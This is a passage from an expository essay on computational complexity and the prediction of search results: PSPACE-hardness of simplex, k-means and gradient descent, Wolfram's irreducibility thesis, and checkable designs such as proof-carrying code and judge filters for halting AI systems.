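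Following the search takes little memory, because each step requires only the current candidate. The standard algorithm problem is therefore in PSPACE whenever candidates are short and each step is quick to compute. It is also PSPACE-complete for many problems, including local max-cut. The aim there is to divide a network's nodes into two groups so that the total weight of the links between the groups is as large as possible, and each step moves one node to the other group.

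Other methods follow a line they are given, and the end-of-line problem is the usual model for them. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) defines it with two circuits, S and P, that each map n-bit strings to n-bit strings. S gives a string's successor and P its predecessor. There is an arrow from v to w if S(v) = w and P(w) = v. Each string has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the arrows form lines and loops. The string of all zeros has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The problem is to find the end of any line, or the start of any other line.

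With three bits there are eight strings, and the arrows might look like this:

- 000 → 101 → 011 → 110
- 100 → 001 → 111
- 010, which has no arrows

The end-of-line problem has three correct answers here: 110, 111 and 100. A checker can confirm each by running S and P a few times. But only 110 is at the other end of the line that starts at 000. Both 110 and 111 are ends, and the circuits show no local difference between them. Following the line is easy with eight strings, but with 300-bit strings the line can contain up to 2^300 of them.

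The easier version defines the class PPAD and is unlikely to be NP-complete, because that would imply that every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which few theorists believe. But Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that finding the other end of the line that starts at 000…0 is PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2018) uses this result to prove that several well-known methods are hard to predict.

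### How the simplex method can run a circuit

The gap between finding some solution and predicting a particular one is especially large in linear programming. A linear program is the problem of maximising a linear expression under linear constraints, such as maximising x + 2y where x and y are not negative and x + 2y is at most 2. An optimum can be found in polynomial time.

The simplex method, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner of the region that the limits allow. A set of variables called the basis describes the current corner, and all variables outside the basis are zero there. Each step brings one variable into the basis and removes another. Dantzig's rule brings in the variable that offers the largest gain per unit. In the example, the method starts at x = 0, y = 0. A unit of y adds 2 and a unit of x adds 1, so y enters the basis. The method reaches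 x = 0, y = 1, where the value is 2, and stops. The corner x = 2, y = 0 also has the value 2, and a rule that preferred x would have stopped there.

*The Complexity of the Simplex Method* (Fearnley and Savani, 2014) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to predict which of several optima the simplex method reaches with Dantzig's rule. Given a linear program, a starting basis and a variable v, the problem is to decide whether v is in the basis of the optimum that the method finds. The result holds however the method breaks ties.

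The proof starts from a different problem that is known to be PSPACE-complete. Given a circuit F that turns n bits into n bits and a starting string B, the task is to decide whether a certain bit of the final string is 0 after F is applied to B, then to its own output, and so on for 2^n rounds. This is hard because F can carry out one step of a computer with n bits of memory, and such a computer must finish or start repeating itself within 2^n steps.

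Fearnley and Savani then build a linear program on which Dantzig's rule carries out all these rounds. They describe it as a Markov decision process, a set of states with several actions available in each. Each action gives a reward and leads to another state, sometimes chosen at random. A policy assigns one action to each state. Policy iteration improves a policy by switching one action at a time, and here each switch corresponds to one step of the simplex method. Dantzig's rule always switches to the action with the greatest appeal, which is the gain from taking that action once and then following the current policy.

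The designers can control the order of the switches by adjusting each action's appeal. Suppose an action would lead to a state worth 100 more than the current one. The designers can make it succeed with probability only 1/200 and otherwise leave the process in the current state, where the action can be repeated. A policy that adopts this action still gains the full 100 in the end, because some attempt will succeed. But the action's appeal is only 0.5, because appeal is the expected gain from one attempt. Actions with greater appeal come first, even if they are worth much less.

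The construction has two main parts.

- A clock passes through exactly 2^n phases. Fearnley and Savani adapted it from an example by Melekopoglou and Condon on which Dantzig's rule needs exponentially many switches. A switch that advances the clock has an appeal between 0.25 and 0.5.
- Two copies of the circuit take turns. In each phase one copy computes F, and the other stores the output as its next input. The switches that do this have an appeal of at least 3.5, so the clock can't advance until they are finished.

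Each gate of the circuit is a small group of states, and a high or low value in one of them stands for true or false. In a NOT gate, for example, the switch that sets the output to true has an appeal of 4 if the input is false, but only 1 if the input is true. While the circuit is computing, other switches with an appeal above 1 are available, so the switch with an appeal of 1 is not made until the other copy has stored the result. Gates closer to the input also have a slightly greater appeal, so that they settle first.

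In an example with three bits, and therefore eight rounds, the starting string is 001. F moves the second and third bits one place to the left, and sets the new third bit to 1 if the old first and second bits differ and to 0 otherwise.

| Phase | Copy that computes | Input | Output, stored by the other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 001 | 010 |
| 2 | second | 010 | 101 |
| 3 | first | 101 | 011 |
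| 4 | second | 011 | 111 |
| 5 | first | 111 | 110 |
| 6 | second | 110 | 100 |
| 7 | first | 100 | 001 |
| 8 | second | 001 | 010 |

The first bit of the final string, 010, is 0. To record this bit in the optimum, Fearnley and Savani add a last switch. Its appeal is only 0.2, so it is not made until the clock has stopped. The switch makes the two settings of the stored bit equally good, so the bit no longer changes. The linear program has optima with either setting, and the one that the simplex method reaches contains the answer.

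We can predict the result of this particular F without running every round. The string returns to 001 after seven rounds, so eight rounds have the same effect as one. A shortcut also works for much longer strings, because each output bit of F depends only on whether an odd or even number of certain input bits are 1. An n-by-n table can describe any rule of this kind. Combining the table with itself gives the table for two rounds, and repeating this gives tables of the same size for four, eight and sixteen rounds. When n is 300, just 300 repetitions cover 2^300 rounds. A general circuit has no such table. Connecting two copies of it gives a circuit for two rounds, but that circuit is twice as large, and after 300 doublings it would be far too large to write down. The theorem implies that no fast method works for every F, unless P = PSPACE.

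### If there is only one optimum

Fearnley and Savani discuss an objection to their theorem, which is that predicting the simplex method's solution is hard only if the linear program has several optima. If it has just one, any fast method for linear programming will find it, and the simplex method must return the same solution. Slightly changing the numbers in a program with several optima might leave it with only one.

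Their second theorem avoids this objection because it concerns the route to the solution. Given a linear program and a starting basis, it is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether Dantzig's rule ever brings a particular, initially nonbasic variable into the basis. The proof doesn't require several optima. It uses the same clock and circuits without the last switch, and the question becomes whether a certain bit that starts as 1 is ever 0 after an even number of rounds. Only even rounds count because only one of the two copies is being watched. In the example, the third bit starts as 1, is still 1 after rounds 2 and 4, and is 0 after round 6, so the corresponding variable enters the basis in the sixth phase.

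The objection is still correct about the result. If a linear program has a single optimum, someone who uses only the final answer can predict it easily, however complicated the steps that lead to it. The second theorem matters if a search's intermediate steps also have consequences, as in Bostrom's scenario.

When a problem has only one solution, predicting what a search will return is easy only if the problem is easy. Valiant and Vazirani showed in 1986 that a fast method for formulas with at most one satisfying assignment would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020), Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues also distinguish a method from the problem it is meant to solve. The simplex method can carry out any computation in PSPACE, although the problem it solves, linear programming, is in P. For gradient descent on a bounded region,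 they give evidence that finding any point where the method would stop is itself hard.

### Games, clusters and gradient descent

Similar results hold for several other methods, though the precise question that is hard differs.

The Lemke–Howson algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies such that neither player can gain by changing only their own. A game can have several equilibria, as in Goldberg's example of the stag hunt. Two hunters get 8 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. This game has three equilibria: both hunt the stag, both hunt hares, or each hunts the stag with probability 1/8. Finding some equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, but Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding one that the Lemke–Howson algorithm would return is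 PSPACE-complete. The algorithm begins by selecting one of the players' strategies, and different selections can lead to different equilibria. The proof covers every selection by placing two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that the selection leaves at least one copy unaffected.

They proved the same for a method designed for prediction. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten wanted a theory of which equilibrium players would settle on. Their tracing procedure starts with a simple game based on what the players initially expect of each other, gradually turns it into the real game, and follows the equilibrium as it changes. This leads to a single equilibrium for almost all games, but finding it is PSPACE-complete even for two players, so the theory's prediction may be infeasible to compute.

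The k-means method sorts data points into k clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats this until nothing changes. Roughgarden and Wang (2016), in *The Complexity of the k-means Method*, proved that it is PSPACE-hard to determine the final centres from the points and the starting centres. Their proof uses k-means to simulate a circuit. The position of a centre stands for true or false, and other clusters gain or lose points depending on where it moves. A further set of points returns the centres to their starting positions with the new input in place. With n layers of these reset points, the circuit runs 2^n times. Roughgarden and Wang conclude that, under the usual assumptions, nobody can speed up the method significantly in the worst case without changing the clusters it returns.

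Gradient descent, which is closer to machine learning, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights in the direction that reduces its error most steeply. *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent* (Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang, 2019) studies the version that takes one training example at a time and cycles through the examples in a fixed order. The paper's main model is a support vector machine, a simple classifier that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. The paper also covers neural networks with one hidden layer.

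In this construction, a weight of 1 stands for true, −1 for false and 0 for a bit that has not been computed yet. The training examples act as instructions. In the simplest setting, an example with input x and label y adds yx to the weight w if ywx is less than 1, and otherwise changes nothing. Two examples are enough to erase a bit. The first, with x = 2 and y = 1, raises a weight of −1 to 1 and leaves a weight of 1 unchanged. The second, with x = 1 and y = −1, lowers the weight from 1 to 0. Longer sequences can copy bits and implement logic gates, so each pass through the data applies a circuit once.

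The question proved PSPACE-hard is whether the first weight is ever positive during training, which is a fine detail of how the weights change. In the same construction the weights approach a single known point, so it is easy to predict roughly where training leads. The proof also needs specially chosen data in a specially chosen order, so the result doesn't apply to training that shuffles the examples at random. Still, if P differs from PSPACE, no fast general method can predict every detail of training in a fixed order.

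Welper (2020), in *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, gives a related construction for the trained network itself. For any training algorithm that always halts, one can extend a network so that gradient descent leaves it with the weights the algorithm would have chosen. Gradient descent takes one more step than the algorithm to do this. The extended network is built by hand for that algorithm and has components that switch parts of it on and off, so the construction shows what gradient descent can be made to do but is little evidence about the networks that people normally train.

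### Which conclusions depend on conjectures

The completeness results are theorems, but concluding from them that no polynomial-time predictor exists requires a conjecture. For the first satisfying assignment in a fixed order, that conjecture is P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, the imaginary subroutine would be an ordinary fast program, and n + 1 calls to it would predict the result.

The results about the simplex method, Lemke–Howson, k-means and gradient descent need only P ≠ PSPACE. This is a safer assumption than P ≠ NP, because PSPACE contains NP, so P = PSPACE would imply P = NP. Predicting where the simplex method stops might still be infeasible even if somebody found a fast method for satisfiability. But Chatziafratis and colleagues point out that nobody has ruled out P = PSPACE.

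Some results about how long these methods run do not depend on unproven conjectures. Klee and Minty proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule can take exponentially many steps, and Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved the same for k-means. Ganian and colleagues explain that some local search problems have starting points from which every route to a local optimum is exponentially long, whatever the pivoting rule. But the result of a very long search can still be easy to predict. For example, a program that counts from 0 to 2^300 in steps of one would never finish in practice, but we know in advance that it would stop at 2^300.

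The PSPACE results also apply only to the pivoting rule in the theorem. Nobody knows whether some other rule always needs only polynomially many steps. If one does, running the simplex method with that rule would be a fast way to predict which solution it returns.

Even P ≠ PSPACE would rule out only predictors that run in polynomial time. Suppose a search takes 2^n steps and a predictor takes 2^√n. For n = 900, the predictor needs about a billion steps, which a laptop can do in seconds, while the search needs 2^900. None of these completeness results rules out such a shortcut. Only the time hierarchy theorem shows that prediction can take nearly as many steps as the search, and it does so for searches built to contradict their predictors.

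## Computational irreducibility and the claim that there is no shortcut

Hardness results in complexity theory concern whole families of inputs, and theorists built some of the hardest cases deliberately. Stephen Wolfram's thesis of computational irreducibility is about programs that nobody built to be hard. According to the thesis, most processes whose behaviour is not obviously simple have no shortcut, even if they consist of one short rule applied to one simple starting point.

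### Wolfram's argument

Much of theoretical physics consists of finding shortcuts. With a formula for an idealised planet's orbit, physicists can calculate the planet's position a thousand years from now without working out its positions in between. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, argues that such a shortcut is possible when the predictor can use more sophisticated computations than the system itself performs. But some physical systems can act as general-purpose computers, and the predictor has no advantage over them because it is also only a computer. He concludes that the only way to learn what these systems will do is to simulate or watch them.

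Wolfram admits that the known ways of turning physical systems into computers are arcane, and that hard questions would be rare if they arose only there. He argues that such questions are common, and that reducibility "may well be the exception rather than the rule". In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he describes an irreducible system as one that nobody can predict without going through almost as many steps as the system itself.

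The book supports the thesis with a more general claim, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations. The book's section *Computational Irreducibility* adds that the threshold for reaching this level of sophistication is rather low, and that observers tend to be as sophisticated as the systems they observe. If so, a predictor is never more sophisticated than a complicated system, and the argument about computers extends to nearly everything complicated.

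This argument has a gap. Two computers are equivalent in the relevant sense if each can simulate the other, which means that they can compute the same things, but not necessarily at the same speed. A laptop that adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time needs about a million steps. The same laptop can find the sum in two steps by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and halving the product. The laptop is no more sophisticated the second time, but its program is better. The equivalence of computers therefore can't show that a particular program has no shortcut.

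### Two rules that differ in one case

Wolfram's best-known evidence comes from cellular automata, which are arrays of cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a row, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next value for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them by reading these eight values as a binary number. Rules 30 and 158 differ only in the next value they give to a 1 between two other 1s.

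| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under Rule 158 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose row 0 has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else. The only combinations that contain the 1 are 001, 010 and 100, and both rules turn all three into 1, so row 1 is 111. For row 2, the combinations from left to right are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. Rule 30 gives 11001 and Rule 158 gives 11101. The next few rows, without the surrounding 0s, are as follows.

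| Row | Rule 30 | Rule 158 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11001 | 11101 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1110011 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 111011101 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 11100110011 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) point out in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* that the rows of Rule 158 follow a pattern. If n is even, row n consists of n/2 copies of 1110 and a final 1. If n is odd, it consists of 111 and then (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. Applying the rule to a row of either form gives a row of the other form, so the pattern continues forever. Someone who follows the rule to row 1,000,000 must compute about a trillion cells, because each row is two cells longer than the last. Someone who uses the pattern can write out the row's two million cells directly, or find any one of them almost immediately.

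Nobody has found a formula like this for Rule 30 or proved that none exists. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether finding the middle cell of row n must take at least about n steps. Some cells are easy to predict. From row 2 onwards, every row starts with 110, and the fourth cell is 0 in even-numbered rows and 1 in odd-numbered ones. But the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, looks random.

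Wolfram's thesis is meant for cases such as a search that goes through the rows of Rule 30 until the middle cell has been 0 in 200 consecutive rows, then returns the number of the last row. If the middle column behaves like tosses of a fair coin, the search should end after about 2^201 rows, far more than any computer could work out. Nobody can say which number it would return, or prove that it would return one. The search has no input, so classes such as NP and PSPACE, which sort infinite families of questions, can't measure how hard it is to predict.

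### Why "no shortcut" is hard to define

Taken literally, the thesis is false for all of these automata, because a program can always skip some steps. The values of seven neighbouring cells seven rows later depend only on those seven cells and the seven on each side. A table with 2^21 entries, about two million, can list the result for every combination of these 21 cells. One lookup then replaces 49 cell updates, so reaching row 1,000,000 of Rule 30 takes about 20 billion lookups instead of a trillion updates.

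The linear speed-up theorem generalizes this trick. If a Turing machine with several tapes takes f(n) steps, then for any fraction ε, another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. A useful definition of irreducibility therefore has to ignore constant factors. On an ordinary computer, ignoring them isn't quite enough, because a predictor can use larger tables for later rows, so its speed-up slowly grows.

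A second problem is that a program can store answers in a table. The fastest program for any single result just prints that result, so Zwirn and Delahaye define irreducibility only for programs that must give the right answer for every row number n. This gives up part of the original thesis. The rule and the starting row are still fixed, but the definition applies to the infinite set of row numbers as a whole, not to any one of them. It also doesn't apply to a search that returns one result and stops.

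Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth applies to single results. The depth of a result is roughly the time it takes to produce it from its shortest description. A program that produces a deep result quickly must be longer than that description and already contain some of the work. Zwirn and Delahaye considered using depth to define irreducibility but rejected it because each answer in a series of yes-or-no answers is a single bit and has almost no depth, even if no program can compute the whole series quickly.

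Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some functions have no fastest program. For any program that computes such a function, another takes only about the logarithm of its running time on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end, so there is no best program to compare with a system's own steps. Blum constructed these functions for his proof, and Zwirn writes in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) that it is widely thought no natural problem is like this. Zwirn assumes that every function he considers has a fastest program, ignoring constant factors.

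### Zwirn and Delahaye's definition

Zwirn and Delahaye define what it means for a predictor to follow a system's path approximately. Requiring it to pass through exactly the same rows as the automaton would be too strict, because a program that computed every row with its 0s and 1s swapped would then count as a shortcut. But a definition based only on the absence of a faster program would leave out Wolfram's idea that a predictor has to follow the system's path.

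1. An enumerating machine takes a number n and writes out rows 1 to n in order. The efficient one does this as fast as possible, ignoring constant factors, and T(n) is the time it takes. For Rule 30, T(n) grows like n².
2. A program M approximates an enumerating machine if, on its way to row n, it writes down intermediate results r1, r2 and so on up to rn, from which a second program P can quickly work out rows 1 to n. The same P has to work for every row.
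3. "Quickly" means in much less time than T(n)/n, the average time that the efficient machine spends on a row.
4. The automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that can find row n for every n approximates an enumerating machine.

If an automaton is irreducible, no program can find row n faster than the efficient enumerating machine by more than a constant factor. To prove this, take any program M that finds row n. Because the automaton is irreducible, M writes down intermediate results. We can interrupt M at each one, use a program P to write out the true row from it, and then let M continue. The interrupted program writes out all the rows in order, so it is itself an enumerating machine and takes at least about T(n) steps, where T(n) is the efficient machine's running time. The interruptions account for only a small part of that time, so M takes about as long without them.

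Step 3 turned out to be too strict. Row n of Rule 30 has 2n + 1 cells and T(n)/n is about n, so P would have to finish in fewer steps than it takes to write out the row. In his 2013 paper, Zwirn allows P a constant multiple of the average time, and a version of the theorem still holds. He also distinguishes functions that are irreducible for every n from those that are irreducible only for infinitely many n. A function that is always 1 when n is even, for instance, can be irreducible only in the second, weaker sense.

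The theorem follows easily because the definition already requires every program to follow the path. Finding something that satisfies the definition is harder, and nobody has proved that any particular automaton or function does. Zwirn and Delahaye proposed candidates including the powers of 2 written in decimal, the factorials, the nth prime number, Rule 30 and Rule 110.

At least three of these examples fail because shortcuts exist. Zwirn notes that a program can find a large power of 3 by squaring a smaller one, which skips most of the powers in between. The same method works for powers of 2. Fast programs for factorials multiply the numbers up to n in pairs, then multiply the products in pairs, and never compute most of the smaller factorials. In 1870 Ernst Meissel found a way to count the primes below a limit without listing them all, and later versions of his method can find the nth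 prime without finding all the earlier ones. The lack of an obvious formula is therefore weak evidence that a process is irreducible.

### An enumeration of small Turing machines

For very small programs, one can check every competitor. Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (January 2026) does this for Turing machines with up to three states and two tape symbols, and compares some of them with four-state machines. Each machine starts at the right-hand end of a binary number, moves along the tape changing digits, and stops when it moves off that end. The digits left on the tape are its output. There are 16 such machines with one state, 4,096 with two, 2,985,984 with three and about 4.3 billion with four.

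The two-state machines that stop on every input compute 189 different functions. For eight of these, even the fastest two-state machine needs about 2n² steps on the hardest n-digit inputs. Some functions take exponential time on every three-state machine that computes them. About 13,000 three-state machines are what Wolfram calls isolates, meaning that no other three-state machine computes the same function, apart from an equivalent twin. When an isolate is slow, no three-state machine computes its function faster.

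The slowest isolate seems to be machine 600720. Given the input 34, which has six binary digits, it takes 315,391 steps and leaves 2^1148 − 1 on the tape.

Lower bounds like these are rare in complexity theory, and they don't depend on any unproven conjecture. One input on which a competitor gives a different answer is enough to rule it out. But the bounds apply only to competitors of the same size. Machine 1342057, for example, takes exponential time to compute an almost trivial function, since the difference between output and input repeats every 16 inputs. Among the four-state machines, 2,220 compute the same function, and one of them needs at most seven steps on all sufficiently long inputs.

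Machine 600720 did better in this comparison because Wolfram found 1,602 four-state machines that compute the same function, and none is substantially faster. His enumeration doesn't cover the roughly 10 trillion five-state machines.

A predictor can be much larger than the program it predicts, so little about prediction follows from the bounds. Being an isolate is also a poor sign of difficulty. Apart from those that never return anything, the one-state machines all compute different functions, so by this test they are all irreducible, although Wolfram says that each of their functions has a simple formula. He expects that as machines get larger, more and more functions will have no significantly faster program of any size, but he is extrapolating from machines with at most four states.

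The enumeration is better evidence that short programs can surprise people who test them. One three-state machine stops on every input up to 41 but runs forever on 42, and another stops on every input up to 150 but runs forever on 151.

### Universal automata with shortcuts

Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation from a suitable starting row. In his 1985 paper, Wolfram treats universality as sufficient for irreducibility, but it implies something weaker. A shortcut that worked for every starting row would speed up every program that Rule 110 can run, and the time hierarchy theorem limits the size of such a speed-up. Zwirn and Delahaye use the same reasoning to show that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than roughly the square of a logarithm.

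This leaves room for large shortcuts on most starting rows, including the simplest, a single 1. From that row, Rule 110 produces a tangle of interacting structures for a little under 3,000 rows and then settles into regular growth, so a predictor can write out later rows directly. All of Zwirn and Delahaye's examples start from a single 1, so Rule 110 seems not to meet their definition either. It could still be irreducible from other starting rows. Zwirn (2023) writes in *Explaining Emergence* that the irreducibility of Rule 110 remains to be proved.

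Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a two-dimensional grid of cells, is also universal. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three. In 1984 Bill Gosper published Hashlife, an algorithm that often finds later states in far fewer steps than the game takes to reach them.

Hashlife uses the fact that a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. The contents of an 8 × 8 square therefore determine the state of its central 4 × 4 cells two steps later. The algorithm stores each distinct square once, together with the future state of its centre, and looks up that state whenever the square reappears. It builds larger squares out of smaller ones, and doubling a square's side doubles the number of steps that one lookup covers. For a square with a side of 2^42 cells, one lookup covers 2^40 steps, or about a trillion.

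The saving depends on how often squares recur. A glider gun, for example, sends out a small moving group of cells every 30 steps, and Hashlife can jump a trillion steps ahead with little work. Working Turing machines built out of Life cells also contain many repeated parts. If the cells look random, few squares recur, and Hashlife can be slower than ordinary simulation. As far as anyone knows, the middle of Rule 30 is like this. Hashlife shows that a universal system can have enormous shortcuts on many of its runs, but this does not count against Wolfram's claim about Rule 30.

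### What the thesis adds to complexity theory

Complexity theory supports part of the claim. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 from arbitrary starting rows is P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in P to speed up by using many processors. Most theorists expect that some problems in P resist this kind of speed-up. If they are right, no predictor can compute row n of Rule 110 in a number of steps that grows only like a power of log n, even with very many processors. But the result concerns the worst starting rows, and it doesn't rule out a single-processor predictor that takes about n steps where the automaton updates n² cells.

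Wolfram's thesis applies even to a single rule run from a single simple starting row, a case about which complexity theory has few results. According to the thesis, no method can avoid even a moderate share of the computation, and such cases are typical. No one has derived any of this from the accepted conjectures of complexity theory, let alone proved it. The main evidence is that people have studied Rule 30 for about 40 years without finding a shortcut. This supports the thesis somewhat, but there may be a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

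### Wolfram's conclusion about AI

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram suspected that the human brain performs an irreducible computation. In essays since 2023, starting with *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, he has applied the idea to AI. He argues that a system that makes full use of its computing power will perform irreducible computations, so it will sometimes surprise its makers. Restricting it to computations they can predict would take away some of its power.

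For exact results, this trade-off is hard to dispute, even without the thesis. If people had a predictor that gave a search's exact result in far fewer steps, they would use it instead of running the search. They run the search because they don't know of a shortcut, whether or not one exists.

The argument is much weaker when people want to predict only some property of the result. The search for 200 consecutive 0s in Rule 30 can't return a row number below 200, even if the rule is irreducible. Some automata that look irreducible also have large-scale features that people can predict. Wolfram acknowledged in 1985 that some questions about irreducible systems may have easier answers. So the capability that an AI system's makers would give up by making it predictable depends on what they need to predict. They might have to give up a great deal of capability, or none, to guarantee that it never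 opens a floodgate, and they can't tell which just from knowing that the system is irreducible.

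## Designing searches whose results can be checked

Rice's theorem and the hardness results limit predictors that must work for any search anyone might write. But the people who build a search also choose which one to build, so if nobody can tell what a program will do, they can write a different one. Similarly, an engineer designing a bridge uses a type of structure whose loads she knows how to calculate, so she doesn't need a general method of telling which arbitrary shapes would stand up.

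Designers can restrict a search so that any result it finds must have a certain property. They can also leave the search unpredictable and check the result before anyone uses it.

### Languages in which every program ends

A simple way to guarantee that programs end is to restrict their loops. In most programming languages, a loop can continue until some condition holds, which may never happen. If a language allows only loops of the form "repeat this n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, every program in it ends. Albert Meyer and Dennis Ritchie studied such a language in 1967. Lean has a more flexible rule for functions that appear in proofs. It requires a reason why the function ends, such as a quantity that shrinks with every call and can't fall below zero. Linux applies a similar test to small programs that users want to run inside the core of the operating system, and rejects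 those it can't show will end.

Goldbach's search has no upper limit, so nobody can write it directly in a language of this kind. A version that stops at 10^30 is easy to write and always ends, but it may find no counterexample below the limit, which would leave the conjecture open.

These languages also leave out some programs that always end. One example is the language's own interpreter, a program I that takes the text of any program p and an input x and returns p's output on x. Suppose that outputs are numbers and that I can be written in the language. Then the language also contains a program, with text q, that takes p and returns I(p, p) + 1. On input q, this program returns I(q, q) + 1. But I(q, q) is by definition the program's output on input q, so a number would have to equal itself plus one. The interpreter therefore has to be written in another language.

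Knowing that a program will end is often of little use. A program that sets x to 1, doubles it 300 times and then repeats some task x times is certain to end, but only after 2^300 repetitions. Even when a program always ends, it is undecidable whether it will return a harmful plan for at least one of its possible inputs. Limiting a program's loops can guarantee that it ends, but designers who want to know more about its behavior have to restrict other parts of it too.

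### Leaving only one possible answer

The simplex method's result is hard to predict when a linear program has several optima, so a designer can add a rule that leaves only one. In the earlier example, every point on the line from x = 0, y = 1 to x = 2, y = 0 is an optimum. If the designer also requires the smallest x among these optima, only x = 0, y = 1 qualifies. Any fast method for linear programming can find this point by finding the maximum, then adding the constraint x + 2y = 2 and minimising x.

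A similar method works for some kinds of machine learning. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its error is (x + y − 2)². The error is zero whenever the weights add up to 2, so where gradient descent ends depends on where it started. Adding a small penalty, 0.01(x² + y²), leaves a single minimum at about x = y = 0.995, and gradient descent with small enough steps approaches it from any starting point. This works because the error forms a single bowl. The error of a large neural network has many separate low points, and a small penalty doesn't generally remove them.

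A unique answer doesn't make a hard problem easy, though, as the first satisfying assignment in a fixed order shows.

### Programs that come with a proof

Proof-carrying code is a way to run programs from untrusted suppliers. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula describes a host computer that accepts such a program only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

1. The host's owner publishes a safety policy, which lists the operations a program may carry out and the conditions that must hold before and after it runs.
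2. The supplier writes the program and gives an invariant for each loop, which is a statement that holds every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop.
3. A simple procedure turns the program, the invariants and the policy into a logical formula. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. The supplier proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The host computes the formula again from the program it has received, and checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the host runs the program as often as it likes without further checks.

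For example, suppose a loop reads a table with entries numbered 0 to 99. A counter i starts at 0 and goes up by 1 each round, and the loop stops when i reaches 100. A suitable invariant is "i is between 0 and 100". It holds at the start, and each round preserves it because the loop continues only if i is below 100. The program therefore reads an entry only when i is between 0 and 99, so it never reads outside the table. This argument covers every round, and it would be just as short if the table had a trillion entries.

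Finding the invariants and the proof may take much ingenuity, but the host needs only the checker. The host's owner has to trust the checker and the policy but doesn't have to trust the supplier. If somebody alters the program on its way to the host, the check will normally fail. Necula points out that if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too.

This is compatible with Rice's theorem, because the host rejects some safe programs whose suppliers couldn't find a proof. But a programmer who writes a safe loop usually has some idea why it is safe, and the invariant records that idea.

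The method guarantees only the properties specified in the policy. One of Necula's examples is a hand-written function that adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires the function to read only permitted memory and to return an integer. A function that always returned 0 would also pass. The requirement to return an integer applies only if the function finishes.

### Building AI from proven parts

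*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems in a similar way, starting with a finite set of models and operations that have been proven aligned and combining them only in ways that preserve alignment. The paper defines alignment with a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for its output on every input. The paper also requires every system to halt, since otherwise there may be no output to judge.

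The approach works well for halting. Each layer of a neural network carries out a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so a finite stack of layers always halts. An agent that keeps calling the network until it classifies a task as finished may run forever. Melo and colleagues would therefore add a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps. They also suggest giving the system a utility function in which the penalty for running eventually exceeds any possible reward. This safeguard is weaker than the counter because it works only if the system actually maximises the function.

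Alignment is harder to preserve than halting. Suppose an operation counts as safe if it opens the floodgates above a town by at most ten centimetres. Fifty safe operations in a row can open them by five metres. Proving that each operation is safe does not rule this out unless the definition of safety also accounts for what the other operations have done. Melo and colleagues assume operations that preserve alignment, but they demonstrate preservation only for halting.

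For a network that takes inputs of L bits, they note that a verifier could run the judge on all 2^L cases, but this is infeasible even for 300 bits, which is less than 40 characters of ordinary text. They therefore prefer a filter that runs the judge on each output as it is produced and, if the judge returns false, substitutes a default output for which the judge returns true. The filter works however unpredictable the network is, provided the network halts.

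With the filter in place, the system is aligned by definition, so the value of that guarantee depends on the judge. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty, and that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. They also assume that every input has an acceptable default. A controller for the floodgates might not have one during a storm, when opening the gates could flood the town and so could leaving them shut until the dam breaks.

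### Proofs from satisfiability solvers

The filter checks a result without predicting it. This makes sense whenever checking is easier than finding, and satisfiability is the standard case. If a SAT solver, a program for such problems, returns an assignment, anybody can quickly confirm it. If it reports that there is none, the user has only its word, and a modern solver is a large, heavily tuned program that may contain bugs. Many solvers therefore also write a proof, which serves as a certificate. Here is a formula that no assignment satisfies:

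(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or c) and (not a or not c)

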